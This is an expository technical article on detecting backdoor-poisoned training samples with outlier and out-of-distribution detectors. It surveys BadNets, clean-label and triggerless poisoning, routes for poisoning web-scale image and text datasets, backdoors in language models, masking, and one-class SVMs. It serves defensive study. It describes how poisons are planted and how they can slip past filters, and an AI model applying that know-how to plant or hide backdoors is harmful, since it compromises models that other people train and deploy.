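# Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Finding Backdoor-Poisoned Training Samples

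## Poisoned training data and how a detector scores it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who cannot modify the finished model can still change its behavior by adding or altering some of the training samples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST's taxonomy includes availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance overall, and targeted poisoning, which changes its predictions on a few chosen inputs. It also includes backdoor poisoning, which trains the model to give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger is present, such as a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. The model works normally when the trigger is absent.

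Routine accuracy tests reveal when a model has become worse at everything, but usually not when it has been backdoored or selectively poisoned, so defenders look for the poisoned samples themselves. One approach starts from the guess that an attacker's samples will look statistically unusual beside ordinary ones. A detector gives every sample an outlier score, which measures how unusual the sample is relative to some reference set, and the defender removes the highest-scoring samples before training the model that will be deployed. Many of these scores come from out-of-distribution detection, the older problem of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. The same scores can also identify dataset watermarks, which are altered samples that a dataset's owner plants to recognise models trained on the data.

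### From a clean image to a backdoored model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took photographs of stop signs from a collection of 8,612 US traffic-sign images. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and added the altered copies to the training set. They then trained a standard detection network on the mixture. To fit the mislabelled copies, the network has to learn a feature that separates them from ordinary stop signs, and the yellow square is what they have in common. It learns to label stop signs as "stop" unless they have the square, in which case it labels them "speed limit".

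At test time the attacker needs only the sticker. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Validation images carry no trigger, so testing on them cannot expose the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In their scenario the attacker ran the whole training job for the victim, whereas most of the detection literature assumes a weaker attacker who supplies only data.

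The standard measure of such an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as the probability that f(T(x)) = y_target, given that y ≠ y_target, where f is the trained model, T adds the trigger to a test input x, and y is the true label of x. The condition excludes inputs that belong to the target class because a model with no backdoor would also assign them that label.

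### True labels and missing triggers

The doctored stop sign is a dirty-label poison, meaning that anyone who looks at it can see that its label is false. To test how easily such poisons can be found, Turner and colleagues hid 100 of them among 50,000 training images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then ranked the training images by the classifier's loss, which is high when it assigns a low probability to an image's label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons. That is one in 15, compared with one in 500 expected by chance, and a person looking through those 300 images would soon notice them.

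A clean-label poison keeps the label a human would give. Adding the patch to correctly labelled images mostly fails, because the model can classify them by their content without learning the patch. When Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of the target class, the ASR passed 50% for only one choice of class. Clean-label backdoor attacks therefore also alter the image slightly, so that its content is harder to learn from. These poisons are hard to spot by eye. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that had altered content and true labels.

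Some poisoning attacks need no trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a single test image that the attacker picks in advance and never modifies. A retailer might use such an attack to make a spam filter block one email from a competitor. Han and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attack by noting that a backdoor must work on every input carrying the trigger, while triggerless targeted poisoning must work on only one input.

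Triggerless poisons can carry false labels too, but researchers mostly study the clean-label version because, as NIST points out, the attack is easy for someone who controls the labels. Some of the best-known detection results therefore concern triggerless, clean-label poisons. Deep k-NN, for instance, removes a sample if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space, the space of internal vectors that a neural network computes for its inputs. Han and colleagues rate it a strong baseline against clean-label attacks. Their own detector, which compares each sample with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, found at least 480 of 500 triggerless poisons in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and discarded less than 2% of the data. That result may not hold for backdoor poisons, which share a trigger and have to influence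 a whole region of inputs.

### How poison reaches a training set

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can get samples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later downloaders receive from it. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. They bought a handful of domains per dataset, served no images, and over six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

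They also tested the effect on a private copy of the dataset. With the captions unchanged, 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each image blocks this method, and six of the ten datasets they examined adopted such checks. But a hash only proves that an image has not changed since it was collected, so an image poisoned from the start would pass.

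In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections as a route for poisoning text data, using simulated comments on archived pages. They found comment platforms on 3.4% of pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many language-model datasets. Of the comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of a recent training corpus.

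Deliberately corrupted text is already getting into web data used to train language models. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026 that came from tools built to trap AI crawlers or feed them errors. One page from such a tool was also in FineWeb, a released training dataset. These tools produce nonsense and false statements without triggers. The finding shows that corrupted text can get into training data, but not how it affects a model.

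### What the defender knows and does

The defender holds the whole dataset and controls the training. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) specify that the defender does not know the poisoning rate (the share of the training set that is poisoned), the trigger, the target, or whether a given sample is clean. Some defences also assume the defender has a clean reference set, a small set of samples verified to be unpoisoned. In Han and colleagues' survey, these sets range from 100 to 10,000 images.

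Huang and colleagues work with CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. Their filtering procedure is typical:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data, poison included.
2. Pass every sample through that model and record its feature vector.
3. Compute an outlier score s for each sample, for example its k-distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in feature space.
4. Rank the samples by score.
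5. Flag every sample whose score exceeds a threshold t, or the top few per cent of the ranking, and remove it.
6. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The first model may well contain the backdoor, and the defender discards it after scoring. It is useful because, having learned the trigger, it gives triggered images distinctive feature vectors. Scoring takes far less compute than training. Huang and colleagues scored all 2.3 million image-caption pairs they had from a web dataset in 15 minutes on four GPUs, while one training run took about 100 GPU-hours. The threshold t is difficult to choose because a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell how many samples to remove. The defender has to set t from the mean and spread of the scores or choose a percentage to remove.

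Few backdoor defences clean the data before training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences operate on the trained model and 33% change the training process. Data cleaning and hybrid methods made up less than 5%. Across all types, researchers had tested the great majority of defences only on dirty-label attacks, and almost never against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it.

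### Measuring a detector

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned samples while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 95 out of 100. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Here it is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%, so more than 99% of the flags are false alarms.

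Precision is low because clean samples outnumber poisons by 9,999 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces far more false positives than true positives, even when the detector catches nearly all of the poisons. If π is the poisoning rate, precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR). For half of its flags to be correct, the same detector would need an FPR of about 0.0095%, roughly a hundred times lower.

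Many papers instead report a single figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean sample. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUC needs no threshold, but it doesn't reflect how rare the poisons are. Huang and colleagues' best scores reached 99.86% against a patch trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, which would contain about 230 poisons, an average of about 3,200 clean samples would still score higher than each poison. For this reason, some papers also report the FPR at 95% TPR, the share of clean data a defender must discard to catch 95% of the poisons.

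A detector with low precision can still be useful. If the defender deletes all 10,094 flagged samples, the dataset loses 1% of its clean data, and the poisoning rate falls from 0.01% to 0.0005%. Huang and colleagues removed the top-scoring 10% of their dataset and retrained. The ASR was then below 1% for most triggers, and clean accuracy had barely changed. For the patch trigger, removing 1% was enough. Clean accuracy held up partly because web data contains a lot of junk, such as placeholder pictures for missing images, which also gets high outlier scores. However, their models classified only about 17% of ImageNet test images correctly to begin with, so the experiment could have missed a loss that would matter in a stronger model.

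Whether five surviving poisons are harmless depends on the attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned training documents planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave about a dozen, probably too few to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who expected the filter could plant 5,000 so that about 250 survived. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned image when the victim retrained just the last layer of a network, so a single missed poison is enough for that attack.

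Deletion also does more harm when the clean outliers are worth keeping, such as rare but legitimate samples. Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that filters can erase the experiences of marginalised people from a dataset. If a human reviews every flag instead, they would have to look at 106 images for each poison found in the worked example. A flag also doesn't show that an attack took place. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports results for a clustering detector on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, over five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The detector flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images in two of the runs and none in the other three.

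Many published detectors have a higher FPR than the 1% in the worked example. *RPP* (2026) reports results for a range of them against ten attacks. Spectral signatures, which scores samples along the main direction of variation in feature space, caught 93.1% of the poisons in a BadNets attack at an FPR of 5.6%. In a dataset of a million, that would wrongly flag about 56,000 clean samples. Activation clustering splits feature vectors into groups and looks for a suspicious one. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it caught 9.3% of the poisons and flagged 26.7% of the clean samples, which is worse than flagging samples at random.

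## In what sense a poisoned sample is out of distribution

Researchers developed out-of-distribution detection to protect models that are already in use. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will give one of those two labels to a photograph of an airplane, sometimes with high confidence, and the detector is meant to flag that photograph. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as detecting test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data. The detector learns what is normal from training data that its designers trust, then checks new inputs against it. In one common benchmark, the training data are CIFAR-10 images and the out-of-distribution samples are photographs of house numbers.

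A defender filtering a training set usually has no trusted data, because the collection that defines "normal" may include the poison. Yang and colleagues class this problem as outlier detection, where the detector has all the observations at once and "in-distribution" means whatever most of them look like. The defender sees only samples from the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, where D is the distribution of clean samples, W is the distribution of poisoned samples and ε is the poison's share. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, call this the embedded scenario, in which no time stamp or record of origin identifies any part of the data as clean. A defender with a clean reference set faces a problem closer to the usual form of out-of-distribution detection.

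Most out-of-distribution research also concerns a different kind of shift, semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class missing from the training data. A backdoor trigger instead causes covariate shift, which changes how an input looks but not its class. A stop sign with a yellow square on it is still a stop sign, and the training set already contains many stop signs. A detector's success at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers is therefore weak evidence that it will find poisoned samples.

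### Three ways to be unusual

Calling a training sample "out of distribution" can mean any of three things, where x is the input and y its label:

- **The input is unusual.** Few samples in the dataset resemble x, so p(x) is low.
- **The input is unusual for its label.** Few samples labelled y resemble x, so p(x | y) is low, even if x would be ordinary under another label.
- **The features are unusual.** Some network φ maps x to a vector φ(x) that lies far from the vectors of other samples.

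These can come apart, as three kinds of sample show.

| Sample | Unusual input? | Unusual for its label? | Unusual features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, false label | Slightly | Yes | Usually, if the network has learned the trigger |
| Faint perturbation, true label | Hardly | Not to a human | Possibly, if the network has learned the trigger |
| Rare but honest image | Yes | Often | Often |

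A visible patch stands out less in the raw data than it does to a person. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran their outlier test directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, some of which had small marks and false labels. The signal was too weak to detect because ordinary images vary so much. The false label is much better evidence, at least for anyone who can recognise the true class.

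A faint clean-label perturbation hardly changes the pixels and leaves the label correct, so a detector's best chance of finding the sample is in its features. Attackers can also make the trigger itself ordinary. The attack in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) overwrites selected features of a program with values taken from the training data, though the combination of values may be new.

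Rare but clean images are difficult to separate from poisoned ones. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes an outlier, which is a low-probability sample from the normal distribution, from an anomaly, which comes from another distribution. If the normal distribution is horses, a zebra is an anomaly, while a horse photographed from directly underneath would be an outlier. Most poisoned samples are anomalies by these definitions, but an outlier score measures rarity, so it can rank a clean image like the unusual horse photo above them.

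Some defences test more than one of these claims. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) trains two detectors on clean validation data. One checks for anomalous features, and the other checks for features that the suspect network maps to an anomalous output.

### Where the features come from

Whether a sample's features are unusual depends on the network that computes them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as out of distribution. The AUC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs because it did not need them to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and no distance measure can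 recover a difference that is missing from the features.

**A network trained on the suspect data** has a reason to represent the trigger. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, show why with a linear classifier that gives class c the score w_c · x. The attacker takes an image x of class s, adds a trigger Δ and labels the result t. Suppose the classifier fits both the original image and the poisoned copy, each with a margin of at least τ:

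- Original image: (w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ
- Poisoned copy: (w_t − w_s) · (x + Δ) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives (w_t − w_s) · Δ ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to cancel the evidence of the image's real content and then supply as much again for the false label. Deep networks are not linear, but Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in a deep network. It also fits the results of Tran and colleagues, who could not separate poisons from clean samples by pixels but could separate them clearly by the features of a network trained on the poisoned data.

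A network trained on poisoned data may still not separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, activation clustering cut the ASR of a patch attack from 98.4% to 3.2%, but had no effect on an attack that used a faint pattern spread over the whole image. They attribute this to the network placing those poisoned samples among the clean images of the target class. Separation also depends on the layer. Most detectors use the layer just before the fully connected ones, but *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) reports that poisoned and clean traffic signs did not separate well there.

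How clearly poisoned samples stand out also depends on how much of the network the defender trains. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found a clear boundary between poisoned and clean samples when the defender fine-tuned a whole pre-trained network on poisoned data, but detection was unreliable when the defender trained only the classification head. There is little evidence from other training setups. *ASSET* (2023) noted that nobody had evaluated the existing detectors outside a single standard setting.

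In Huang and colleagues' CLIP experiments, poisons were easier to find when the network had learned the backdoor better, but not always. With a clean-label trigger, the k-distance reached an AUC of 96.75% on an image encoder that learned the backdoor well (95% ASR) and 69.22% on another that learned it poorly (19% ASR). But with a trigger that warps the image, the AUC on the second encoder was 98.45%, even though the ASR was only 12.2%.

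Where a poison lies in feature space depends on whether the network was trained with labels. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data with and without labels. With labels, the poisons formed a separate cluster in both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Without labels, the networks learned to group images by content, and each poison lay near images of its true class. A dirty-label poison then has ordinary features but a different label from its neighbours, and Wang and colleagues built a filter that uses this mismatch. It removed all but 3.2% of 1,000 poisons and kept 88.95% of the clean images. The few dozen remaining poisons still produced an ASR of 68.9% after retraining. Also correcting the labels of confidently rejected images reduced the ASR to 4.2%. A clean-label poison would pass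 such a filter because its neighbours share its label.

A network trained only on clean data has the advantage that the attacker had no influence on its features, but it has never had to learn the trigger. It may classify a stop sign with a yellow square as an ordinary stop sign, which can reveal that the sample's label is wrong but not that the square is a trigger. Turner and colleagues' classifier found mislabelled poisons this way. The network might also react to a clean-label perturbation designed to make the image harder to recognise, but this isn't guaranteed.

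**A network trained on another dataset** has the same blind spot, and many of its features may be irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUC of one distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions depended on the kind of out-of-distribution data, so a defender who has never seen the poison cannot choose them. A downloaded network may also have a backdoor.

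### Masking

Even when the features represent the trigger, a detector can miss poisoned samples because several of them lie close together and make one another look normal. This failure is called masking.

In this example, 100 clean samples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along one direction in feature space. The defender computes the mean and standard deviation of all samples, clean and poisoned, and flags any sample more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. A single poisoned sample at 10 hardly moves the mean and lies about 7 standard deviations from it, so the detector flags it. With 25 poisoned samples at 10, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 4.1. Each poisoned sample is then (10 − 2) / 4.1, or about 1.95, standard deviations from the mean, and the detector flags none of them.

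Moving the poisons further out would not expose them, because it would also increase the standard deviation. When poisons at a single point make up a share ε of the collection, their score stays below √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2 in this example. Once ε reaches 10%, the poisons cannot cross a threshold of 3 at any distance. That share is easier to reach when the detector examines each class separately, as many do. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, 500 poisons made up about 1% of the training set but 9% of the class whose label they carried.

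Nearest-neighbour distances can fail in a similar way when a poison's neighbours are other poisons. But as a group, the poisons in the example raise the variance along that direction from 1 to 16.8, and some detectors look for this kind of stretching instead of isolated points.

### The argument that detection needs assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the whole task is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Their reasoning has five steps:

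1. Robust statistics can guarantee good results on contaminated data only by relying on known structure in the clean distribution, for example that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
3. A trigger can be a feature that natural images already contain.
4. Without further assumptions, then, a detector cannot tell a trigger from any other feature that predicts a label.
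5. Every backdoor defence therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not, and can fail when an attack violates it.

The argument depends most on the third step, which Khaddaj and colleagues support with examples. They pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet images without changing the labels. A model trained on those images was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to an image of something else. They also made an unmodified ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture. Earlier researchers had done the same with deer antlers on CIFAR-10. An honest photographer could have collected the same pictures of cats in hats, and the dataset would then contain no attack.

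Some of these examples are weaker than others. A picture with a tennis ball added contains a tennis ball, so calling the model's answer a backdoor is a stretch. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the pasted hats as only somewhat realistic, though they expect better editing to fix that. All the examples also involve true labels. A dirty-label attack creates contradictions between images and labels, which give the defender additional evidence. Using that evidence still requires the mild assumption that most honest labels are correct.

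Another reply is that the defender may not care who put the feature there. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a web dataset with no known attack. They recovered trigger patterns for the cake from two models, and adding these patterns to other images gave ASRs of 92.38% and 98.92%. A defender would want to remove that backdoor even though it was probably accidental. The reply has limits because a model also needs many of its strong features, and removing every image with a tennis ball, for example, would remove the tennis-ball class.

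Khaddaj and colleagues' own proposal is close to this reply. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which one more training example changes the model's output most. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure these effects. In seven of eight attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUC of at least 97%.

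In the eighth, where 5% of the data were dirty-label poisons, the AUC was 60.9% because each half of the data already held so many poisons that one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 99.34%, but the researchers diagnosed the problem by examining the known poisons, which a real defender could not do. Those figures come from testing the assumption. The detection algorithm, which has to find the poisons without knowing which samples they are, had AUCs between 74.4% and 95.5%.

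*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result that holds even when the defender knows the clean distribution exactly. The defender has to decide whether a training set contains poison. If the set of possible samples is infinite, then for every detector there is some pair of clean and poisoned distributions on which it does no better than chance. This holds even for distributions that barely overlap. If the set of possible samples is finite, the paper gives a minimum number of training samples the defender needs. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and an error rate of 10%, the defender would need at least 10^3697.

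The theorem covers the worst case over all possible distributions, but real photographs are far from arbitrary. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack or the data. The practical question is how hard it is for an attacker to break that assumption. Many of the detectors in later sections rely on latent separability, and some attacks are designed to violate it.

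### Filtering and robust learning

A defender could also skip detection and try to train on the poisoned data a model that resists the backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked whether this problem differs from detection.

They trace backdoors to a learning problem's memorization capacity, which is the number of separate regions of input space that a classifier could label arbitrarily while still labelling clean data correctly with probability 1. Suppose clean inputs occupy only 50 dimensions of a 1,000-dimensional space and the classifier is linear. The capacity is then at least 950, and a trigger can push inputs in a direction that clean data never use. The backdoor is out of distribution in the exact sense that it occupies a region where clean data have zero probability. In their framework, no backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is zero.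 If the attacker's triggers can reach at least one such region, a successful attack exists, and the number of poisoned samples required does not grow with the amount of clean data.

They then show that filtering out poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent. Their measure is the robust loss, the share of samples that a classifier gets wrong when an adversary may apply the worst allowed trigger to each one. The result has two directions:

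- **From filtering to robust learning.** Suppose poison makes up at most a third of the data. If a filter can keep nearly all the clean samples and leave a set on which some classifier has low robust loss, the defender can learn a classifier with low robust loss on new data.
- **From robust learning to filtering.** Suppose poison makes up a share α of the data, with α at most a sixth. If an algorithm can learn a robust classifier even when the share is 2α, the defender can use it to build an adequate filter.

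The filter does not have to catch every poison. It only has to remove enough for robust training on the rest to work.

The equivalence is proved under strict conditions. There are two classes, the poisons carry false labels, and some available classifier labels all the clean data correctly. The defender knows the full family of triggers the attacker might use, and none of them changes an input's true class. There must be enough clean data, and the VC dimension of the robust loss, a measure of its complexity, must be finite so that low loss on a large enough training set carries over to new data. The equivalence concerns what is possible with enough samples. It extends to what is computationally feasible only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which Manoj and Blum warn may be intractable.

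Huang and colleagues cite this theorem to support filtering CLIP's training data, and they call its assumptions mild. But the theorem does not cover their case, because CLIP does not sort images into two classes and their defender knows nothing about the trigger. It also does not show that an outlier score is a good enough filter, which has to be tested by experiment.

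## One-class support vector machines

An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) learns from two labelled classes. Given feature vectors of cats and dogs, it finds the boundary with the widest margin between them, then labels a new image by the side it falls on. A defender looking for poison usually can't train such a classifier because they have no labelled poisons. A one-class SVM needs only one group of samples. It learns a boundary around most of them and treats anything outside as an outlier. Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, formulated this as finding a function that is positive where the data lie and negative everywhere else.

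### The optimisation problem

Let z_1, …, z_n be the feature vectors of the n samples in one class. The method maps each vector z to a point Φ(z) in a new space, then looks for a plane that has most of the mapped samples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. The origin stands in for the missing second class. The problem is to choose w, ρ and ξ_1, …, ξ_n so as to

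minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i − ρ

subject to w · Φ(z_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

- **w** is a vector perpendicular to the plane, and **ρ** is an offset. The plane lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so a short w and a large ρ push it outward.
- **ξ_i** is the slack of sample i, meaning how far the sample falls short of the plane. It is zero for samples on the correct side.
- **ν** is a number between 0 and 1 that the defender chooses. It sets the price of slack, and a small ν makes it expensive to leave a sample out.

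The solution has the form w = Σ α_i Φ(z_i), where the weights α_i add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). The decision function is the sign of

g(z) = Σ α_i K(z_i, z) − ρ.

The kernel K(z_i, z) = Φ(z_i) · Φ(z) measures how similar two samples are. A sample with negative g(z) is outside the boundary. The samples with positive weights are the support vectors, and the rest don't affect g.

The usual choice is the radial basis kernel, K(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. It equals 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 for vectors a distance σ apart and 0.01 at 3σ. Therefore g is low for a sample far from the support vectors, so −g can serve as an outlier score.

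### What ν controls

ν bounds from above the fraction of training samples outside the boundary, and it bounds from below the fraction that are support vectors. Both bounds follow from the weights. Any sample outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn samples can have that much. And since no sample can have more, at least νn samples must have some weight.

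The upper bound limits how much poison the boundary can catch. If a class has 5,500 samples, 500 of them poisoned (the proportions in the experiment by Tran and colleagues described earlier), then with ν = 0.01 at most 55 samples can fall outside the boundary. Even if all 55 are poisoned, the defender flags only 11% of the poison and trains on the other 445 poisoned samples.

Catching all 500 this way would require a ν of at least 9.1%, which the defender can't work out without knowing the poisoning rate. Setting ν high to be safe discards clean data in every class, whether or not the class is poisoned. The documentation for *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, the scikit-learn implementation, lists a default of 0.5, which allows the boundary to exclude up to half of the samples.

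### Spheres and deep networks

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, looked for the smallest sphere around the data instead of a plane. Their method is now usually called support vector data description (SVDD). In Chang, Lee and Lin's formulation, it chooses a centre a and a radius R to minimise R² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to ‖Φ(z_i) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0. A larger constant C penalises samples outside the sphere more heavily. A new sample is an outlier if its squared distance from a exceeds R².

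With a radial basis kernel, the sphere and the plane give the same boundary. The weights in SVDD maximise

Σ α_i K(z_i, z_i) − Σ Σ α_i α_j K(z_i, z_j).

Every sample has a similarity of 1 to itself and the weights add up to 1, so the first term is always 1. That leaves only the double sum to minimise, and the one-class SVM minimises the same sum to find its weights. Setting C = 1/(νn) also makes the limits on the weights the same, so the cap of 55 applies to SVDD too.

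*Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) describes the method as robust to outliers in the training data. The slack terms let the sphere leave out some samples, but only up to the same cap. Training can also use negative examples to tighten the sphere, which might help a defender who has already identified a few poisoned samples.

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network. Training moves the network's outputs for normal samples toward a chosen centre, and a new sample's outlier score is the squared distance between its output and that centre. If a defender trained the network on a poisoned class, training would also move the poisoned samples' outputs toward the centre, which could make them harder to find.

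Deep SVDD's results on ordinary images are modest. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors on CIFAR-10 by treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Deep SVDD had an average AUC of 64.8% when trained on 5,000 normal images and 61.1% when trained on 100. The test included no triggers, so it provides little direct evidence about detecting poisoned samples.

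### Ranking samples instead of using the boundary

The score g is continuous, so the defender can ignore the fitted boundary, sort the class's samples by g, and remove the lowest 10%, whatever value of ν was used in fitting.

A one-class SVM can exclude clean samples while keeping every poison. Suppose that along one direction in feature space, the 5,000 clean samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all 500 poisons sit at 10. The defender fits a one-class SVM with ν = 0.01 and a very wide kernel. As the kernel widens, the boundary approaches a sphere around the data, which in one dimension is an interval. Here the interval runs from about −2.55 to 10. It excludes about 27 clean samples at the far left and none of the poisons, which lie on its edge.

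No kernel width would change this. The 500 poisoned samples are identical, so they must all fall on the same side of the boundary. Since ν allows at most 55 samples outside it, all 500 must be inside.

The ranking from the same fitted model is much better. The centre of the interval is about 3.7, so the poisons are about 6.3 away from it, and only the 27 or so excluded clean samples are further out. If the defender removes the 550 lowest-scoring samples, this removes all 500 poisons and 50 clean samples. This example is easy, though, because the poisons are far from everything else.

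### Kernel width and tight groups of poisons

The ranking also depends on the kernel width. *One-class Classification*, a Delft University of Technology page on SVDD, explains that changing the width of a Gaussian kernel moves the solution between a plain sphere and a Parzen density estimate, which scores a point by how many samples lie close to it. A plain sphere scores a sample by its distance from the centre of the class. The density estimate is open to masking because it rates a sample as more normal when it has close neighbours, even if those neighbours are also poisons.

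The effect is easiest to calculate at ν = 1. Every weight must then be 1/n, and g is the sample's average similarity to the whole class, minus a constant. For the class in the example above:

| Kernel width σ | Average similarity, poison at 10 | Average similarity, clean sample at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.045 |

The poison's value is the same in both rows because the 500 identical poisons, which make up 9.1% of the class, produce all of it. At a width of 1, the poisons look unusual, and only about 26 clean samples score lower. At a width of 0.05, a clean sample has too few neighbours within the kernel's range, so the poisons look like the most normal samples in the class.

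A narrow kernel can also break the fitted boundary into separate pieces, one of which may enclose only the poisons. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (2017) states that a small width leads to overfitting and proposes a way to choose the width automatically. But such a rule is meant to describe the given data well, and in a suspect class those data include the poison.

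With a very wide kernel, a one-class SVM scores samples by their distance from a single centre, so it misses poisons that lie in a gap between groups of clean samples, such as between cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side. A defender could pick a suitable width if they knew where the poisons were, but they don't know this in advance.

### Tests on poisoned training data

Direct tests of one-class SVMs on poisoned training sets seem to be rare. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) reported the clearest one in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, using one-class SVMs as a baseline for their own filter, Deep k-NN. They fitted a separate SVM to the deep features of each CIFAR-10 class, with a radial basis kernel and ν = 0.01. The SVMs removed 168 of 800 poisons in one attack and 114 of 510 in another, while Deep k-NN caught nearly all of them. Both attacks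 were triggerless, so the results may not carry over to backdoors.

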